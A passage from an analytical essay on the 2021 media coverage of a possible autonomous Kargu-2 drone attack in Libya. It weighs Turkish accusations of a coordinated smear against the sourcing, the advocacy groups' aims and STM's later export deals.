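The corrections came quickly, and mostly from the same Western media and experts. In the NPR story on WRVO, Ulrike Franke of the European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, said she was "still unclear on why this is the news that has gotten so much traction". She told The New York Times that the Panel had not said how independently the drone acted or how much control people had over it. On whether Libya looked like a groundbreaking moment, she wrote, "Not really." In the same article, Kallenborn, whose piece had started much of the coverage, said it was unclear whether the drone had selected its own target or had harmed anyone while acting autonomously.

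NPR also reported that Jack McDonald, the war-studies lecturer, was unsure which mode the drone had been in, and two days later The Verge covered his views at much greater length. In the text that Rešlová reprints, he also explained why the same weapon could look sensational or routine. Some people call loitering munitions lethal autonomous weapons and others "just call them 'loitering munitions'", he said, because the line between automated and autonomous has shifted over the decades. The Verge concluded that for many experts the attack would not be news even if it had happened as described.

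Kallenborn was even more candid in an article from his university, George Mason. He called the Libyan case "not a particularly spectacular or even clear example" of autonomous weapons use, but said the attention would be a major development if it made the world discuss such weapons seriously. He was publicly stating the weakness of his own example, so it seems too harsh to read this as an admission that the cause mattered more than the facts, as a suspicious Turkish reader might.

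In June 2026, New Scientist published *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (listed under Oxford Internet Institute, 2026), about a Ukrainian test two years earlier. The headline omits "may have", although the institute's summary attributes the account to one senior figure in Ukraine's defence industry. If anything, the magazine was more cautious about the Turkish drone in 2021 than about a Western-backed army's drones five years later.

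### Whether the groups acted together

Human Rights Watch and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots were connected through Mary Wareham, a founding coordinator of the Campaign, who commented on the drone for The New York Times as arms advocacy director at Human Rights Watch. So there was a campaign in the ordinary political sense, and it used the Libyan case.

Its aim, though, was a treaty for all states. Stop Killer Robots addressed its demands to governments in general and didn't mention Turkey. Human Rights Watch blamed Russia and the United States for blocking negotiations, and said of Turkey only that the Kargu-2 came from there. It also wrote that loitering munitions allow a human operator "to monitor and intervene". STM's chief executive made a similar point in the drone's defence a few weeks later. An organisation trying to discredit the Kargu-2 would probably have left that out.

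The timing looks less suspicious than TurDef suggested. Article 36, another group that campaigns for rules on these weapons, quoted the Panel's two sentences in full the week after Maurer's speech, and called the overlap between the speech and the wider release of the UN report coincidental. Article 36 had an interest in saying so, but it did so before TurDef had accused anyone. TurDef also gave no evidence that the Bulletin had worked from the Human Rights Watch article. Kallenborn was sympathetic to the Campaign's warnings, but he could have found the same UN paragraph without its help.

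### The missing Harop

Anyone writing an article about Libya had an obvious reason to leave out the Harop. Human Rights Watch had mentioned the Israeli drone in connection with Azerbaijan's war over Nagorno-Karabakh, and the Panel's sentence about Libya named only the Kargu-2, along with a general reference to "other loitering munitions".

The two weapons also raise different worries. bne IntelliNews described the Harop as homing in on radio emissions, while STM says the Kargu-2 uses machine learning to recognise objects, including people. Kallenborn told The Verge, in the article that Rešlová reprints, that a child in the street won't be carrying a high-powered radar, but image-recognition software might mistake the child for a soldier. If the worry is mistaken identity, the Kargu-2 is the better example, regardless of which country made it.

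The press as a whole did not protect Israel either. bne IntelliNews gave Israel's Harop two paragraphs and a photograph, and wrote that it can operate fully autonomously. The Verge used the older Israeli Harpy as its main comparison and noted that its manufacturer advertises it as "an autonomous weapon for all weather".

TurDef's complaint is still partly justified. The Kargu-2 looked like a historic first only to readers who didn't know that weapons able to select radar targets on their own had existed for decades. An article that mentioned the Israeli drones would have had to explain why image recognition made the Kargu-2 different, and would have been less dramatic.

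### A better version of the complaint

The claim that the UN report singled out Turkey is hard to support, because the Panel also found violations by the Emirates, Jordan, Russia and others. Some of the coverage also mentioned other countries' involvement. The New York Times listed the governments backing Haftar, including Russia, the Emirates and "at times, France", and Trimble and Complex mentioned that the Emirates had supplied the Pantsir missile systems.

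But the press did single out Turkey's drone, picking a brief passage about it from a 548-page report on embargo violations by many countries because the passage suggested killer robots. The claim was thinly sourced; Trimble read the footnotes as attributing it to a single confidential source. Axios, The Independent and NPR printed no comment from STM or the Turkish government, and didn't mention having asked for one. Inverse wrote that Turkey had deployed the drone, although the Panel had not said who launched it. A Turkish official could fairly object to all of this without believing that anyone in the West had planned it.

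The New York Times sent STM a message but got no reply. After the company spoke, the trade press covered its side, for instance in Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*.

The story also reached the press at a sensitive time for Turkey's drone industry. The EurAsian Times reported that Canada suspended sales of advanced drone technology to Turkey in April 2021, accusing it of using Canadian equipment to help Azerbaijan against Armenia. Turkish officials had just lost a Western supplier, so they had reason to be wary of another Western story about their drones. The suspension doesn't show that the Kargu-2 coverage was connected to it, however. It came before any of that coverage and concerned a different war, and TurDef mentioned neither Canada nor exports.

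### Exports after 2021

The coverage did not keep the Kargu off the market, if that was the aim. On 21 July 2021, about two months after the coverage began, STM announced the drone's first export contract, with an undisclosed customer and delivery due that year. The drone had already undergone trials in several countries, so talks on the contract may well have started before the controversy.

In May 2022 Güleryüz said that at least 20 countries were interested in buying the Kargu-2, according to Editorji. That figure came from the seller and refers to interest, not orders. By May 2025 the drone had gone to more than ten countries on three continents, according to *Turkey’s STM KARGU AI Drone Secures First Armor-Piercing Export Deal* (2025), a summary in the OECD's AI incident database. A language model wrote the summary and mistakenly treated all these sales as a first export contract, so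 the number is only a rough guide.

The most telling sale came in January 2026, when STM announced the Kargu's first European contract, with a country in both NATO and the European Union (*KARGU and ALPAGU Head to Europe*, 2026). STM said 15 countries use its drones, but that figure covers all its models.

The coverage may still have done harm, since nobody knows how many Kargus STM would have sold without it. Demand for small attack drones may have risen for other reasons, and some governments may have stayed away without saying so. The drone's reputation has lasted. Another machine-written summary in the same database, OECD's *AI-Powered KARGU Drones Deployed and Exported for Lethal Military Use* (2025), still describes it as capable of lethal strikes "without direct human control". STM ended its 2026 announcement by saying that operators control both target detection and engagement, so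 the company apparently thinks buyers or the public still need to hear it. The coverage could also have helped sales. Editorji mentioned both the attack without an operator's command and the high demand in one headline, and some armies might have seen the reported autonomy as a reason to buy.

The sales also don't show that the coverage was innocent, because the number of drones STM sold afterwards has no bearing on whether anyone published a claim knowing it was false or not caring whether it was. Sales could rise or fall after either a smear or an accurate report. The 2026 contract does suggest that at least one NATO government either didn't believe the story about Libya or didn't mind it.
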